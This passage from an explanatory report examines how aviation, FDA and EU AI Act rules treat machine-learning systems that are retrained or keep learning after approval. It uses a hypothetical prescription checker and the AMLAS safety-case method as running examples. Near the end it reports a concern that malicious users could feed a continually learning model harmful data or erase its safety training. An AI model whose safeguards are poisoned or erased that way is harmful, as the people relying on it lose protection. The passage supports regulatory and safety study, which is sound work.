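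A frozen model can still be replaced with a retrained one, which could go through safety assessment and approval as a new version. Air traffic services, for example, already have to assess the safety of changes to their equipment, software and procedures, and obtain an authority's approval.

The best reason for freezing a model's weights comes from what EASA calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with enough confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements and generalizes to new data. That evidence applies to one trained model, so if the weights change between two flights, the applicant hasn't shown these things about the model now on board.

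Freezing a model does not make its rare failures easier to find, so EASA also limits where designers may use learned components. In aviation, each component has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA accepts models trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It says the industry has little operating experience with EASA's guidance and no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a component a lower level if an independent component backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for learned components. Butler and Finelli's warning about assumed independence is a good argument for that restriction.

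The applicant must also define the conditions in which the system will operate, including ranges that depend on one another. For the prescription checker, these might be adult patients, a list of drugs, and a dose range for each body weight. The newborn ward would fall outside these limits, so the approval would not cover it. Setting such limits is a sensible way to deal with out-of-distribution failures, provided somebody notices when the hospitals use the checker outside them.

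The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much people rely on the output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By that reasoning, a checker would need less evidence if pharmacists always redo each check themselves than if they rely on it when it raises no alert.

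A third issue of the guidance was open for comment until August 2026. According to EASA's announcement, this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and advanced automation that may operate without a person present. The announcement does not mention online learning. Reinforcement learning does not imply online learning, because a developer can train a model by reward and then freeze the model.

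The main objection to freezing a model is that the world keeps changing. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report, argues that many systems will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even within their approved conditions. It recommends an "outer loop", in which engineers detect these novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. This is compatible with freezing each version only if new versions are approved quickly. If each new version of the checker took six months to approve, the hospitals would spend that time using a model that had learned nothing about their dialysis patients.

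### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, the United States Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

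| Part | Contents | Example for the prescription checker |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Weekly retraining on prescriptions from adult wards, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates | A fresh labelled sample, a fixed set of lethal doses, and a pass mark for each |
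| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, with ways to control the risks | The risk that a new version forgets how to handle a rarely used drug |

The test data must represent the device's intended patients and be independent of the training and tuning data. The manufacturer must also explain how it keeps the test data away from the model's developers. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a version fails them and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release that version.

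A change outside the plan falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The developer of the checker could not use a plan for adult wards to extend the device to newborns, or make a permitted change without running the tests in the plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

The strongest argument for this approach is that the FDA reviews the update procedure once and the manufacturer then tests every version it produces. Cross-validation could help support the procedure, and tests on fresh data could catch an unusually bad version. A pass mark fixed in advance also prevents the slow decline that can occur when a developer compares each version only with the one before.

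The plan is weaker against changes that nobody foresaw. The manufacturer must describe its modifications specifically enough for the FDA to judge them, but hospitals may next face a disease or drug that did not exist when the FDA approved the plan. The plan also needs safeguards, such as the approval methods of Feng and colleagues and the learning and potential measures, against reused test data and changes in the patient population.

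The approach works well for models updated in separate versions. A plan can also include updates that the software installs automatically, but the approach is harder to apply to a model that learns continuously. If the weights change with every prescription, there is no finished version to test before patients depend on it.

### Learning under continuing oversight

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in certain products. Three of the Act's articles matter most for systems that keep learning.

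Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If the system keeps learning, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This covers the feedback loop that arises when the system fails to flag a lethal dose and the hospital records that dose as safe.

Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act borrows much of the FDA's approach, but providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so an outside body may never have reviewed the planned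 changes.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that it still complies. The best reason to rely on such monitoring is that live use includes patients and situations that no earlier test contained. But monitoring reveals a lethal miss only after it has happened.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit duties that overlap with equivalent protections in certain product laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

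Aviation has a separate regulatory route. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the main aviation safety regulation as well as the AI Act. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to bring the part of the Act that contains Article 15 into aviation. An aircraft component and a recruitment tool may therefore face different rules on learning after release, even though the same Act reaches both.

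### Numerical limits on rare failures

Of the three regimes, only aviation has an established numerical limit for the rarest and worst failures, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit applies to aircraft systems, and regulators do not convert a software component's assurance level into a failure rate. EASA bars learned components from the levels at which such a failure could begin. No one has shown by testing that a learned component meets the limit.

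The FDA sets no general limit on rare failures for devices that change under a plan. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria, and the agency decides whether they are adequate for that device. A criterion that looks strict can still allow many deaths. Suppose the plan requires the checker to catch 95% of lethal doses. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a lethal dose, the hospitals write about 200 such prescriptions a week, and a version that just met the criterion would miss ten of them.

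The AI Act also sets no numerical limit. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the figure to technical standards and to the provider, who must state the achieved accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider could meet that duty by reporting an average accuracy of 99%, without giving any figure for lethal misses.

### Held-out results in a safety case

Engineers often organise safety evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim. A held-out test result is one piece of evidence in a safety case.

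Suppose the hospitals want to claim that fewer than one lethal dose in ten million prescriptions gets through. The checker misses one lethal dose per million prescriptions, and a fixed dose limit outside the model stops nine out of ten of those misses, which leaves one in ten million. Held-out results could support only the checker's miss rate. The nine-out-of-ten figure needs evidence about the particular doses that the checker misses. If a third of them are standard doses that are lethal to patients with an enzyme deficiency, the dose limit can stop at most two-thirds of the misses, and at least one lethal dose per three million prescriptions gets through.

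Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such arguments. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, describes its six stages, which run alongside model development.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer of the checker would have to argue | Effect of a weekly update |
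|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | How the checker's errors could lead to a death | Usually none |
| Requirements | Which miss rate is tolerable, and for which patients | Usually none |
| Data management | That the data cover those patients and have reliable labels | The new data need checking |
| Model learning | That the training method and its settings are suitable | The latest training run needs checking |
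| Model verification | That this version meets the requirements on independent data | The tests need repeating |
| Deployment | That the version works in the live system, with a fallback if it fails | The connections and fallback need checking |

Cross-validation mostly belongs to the stage in which developers train and adjust the model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) separates the frequent evaluation that developers use to adjust training from verification on an independent dataset. The verification set may also contain cases that testers chose deliberately, such as known lethal doses. A cross-validation score that developers used to choose settings therefore does not count as verification.

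The data argument needs more than a large dataset. The National Academies recommend dividing the system's intended conditions into scenarios, with data and an accuracy target for each. A separate team should collect the verification data. Learning methods usually minimise average error, so they can gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones. Targets for each scenario prevent a good average from hiding poor accuracy on rare cases, and the developer can set stricter targets where an error would do more harm.

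Testing against a catalogue of scenarios makes some rare failures much easier to check for, but only if their scenarios are in the catalogue. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 within every scenario, a developer would need 3,000 tests per scenario without a failure, or 1.5 million tests for a catalogue of 500 scenarios.

Enforcing limits on a model's use requires a detector for inputs outside those limits, and the detector can fail too. The National Academies warn that a detector can miss a novel input if the network never learned to represent the feature that makes it novel. A checker trained only on adults might barely represent age, so its detector could fail to flag a newborn. Engineers can test a detector on unusual inputs held out of training, but they must assume that those inputs resemble future ones. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before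 deployment.

The fallback should therefore work even when the model is uncertain or the detector has missed something. A driverless car that cannot identify an object ahead can slow down and get a better view. The checker could send an uncertain prescription to a pharmacist, and a simple rule could use the date of birth to block prescriptions for newborns without relying on the model. The National Academies consider current learned components inadequate for safety-critical use on their own, partly because the usual statistical methods give rare events too little weight.

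### Reusing parts of the argument

Retraining can invalidate a safety case because even a small change in the data may alter the model in unexpected ways. According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice would be to repeat the whole AMLAS process after every retraining. They propose transfer assurance as a less laborious alternative, in which developers keep the parts of the argument that still hold and reassess the rest.

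The first step is to find the assumptions in the original argument that could stop being true, and to monitor them. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. Its safety case depends on the speakers being adults, so a monitor should react when a child speaks. In another example, an object classifier is 87% accurate and encounters a certain kind of object once every ten hours, so it would misclassify one about every 77 hours. If it began to encounter those objects every five hours, errors would be twice as frequent even at the same accuracy.

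When a monitor raises an alert, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They may restrict the system's use instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they choose a method that also limits the assurance work, such as keeping most layers of a neural network fixed and training only the last few, an idea from transfer learning.

This could save much of the work on the unchanged parts of the argument, but it does not justify skipping the final tests, because changing only the last layer of the prescription checker could still reverse its classification of a lethal dose. Picardi and colleagues present transfer assurance as a concept with open problems, and they consider only offline retraining. Their impact assessment also depends on human judgement, which would be hard to fit into Cursor's five-hour release cycle.

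### Rules tied to a released model

Much of the policy for the most advanced AI models also relies on tests of a particular model before release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this model-level governance. This approach works best if a developer can find a model's dangerous abilities and restrict them before anyone else uses the model.

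They argue that it becomes less effective as more improvements come from outside the base model. Users can give a model more computing time for each answer, connect it to better software, or combine it with restricted data or equipment. In one of their examples, a small model matched the larger o3-mini after researchers gave it a better way to use extra computing time. Tests of a locked model can therefore underestimate what the model will do in use, even though its weights never change.

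Continual learning would make test results an even less reliable guide to how a model behaves in use. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it harmful data or if new training erases its safety training. They present this as a future problem and don't test it themselves, but the experiments on fine-tuned language models and self-improving agents make the concern plausible.

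One objection is that the base model may still determine most of what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models will remain useful but also want rules for the companies that develop them, the systems built on them, the agents that act for users and the cloud services that run them. Rules for companies seem most relevant to continual learning, because they could govern the update procedure as the FDA's plans do. Goemans and colleagues also suggest monitoring after release, but its value would depend on how the developer implements continual learning.

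Developers mostly tie their own safety cases to deployment decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before public release when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The framework sets no numerical limit on rare failures. Because the reviews take place before deployment, a model that trains during use would need a safety case that limits what each update may change and specifies which measurements would stop the training.
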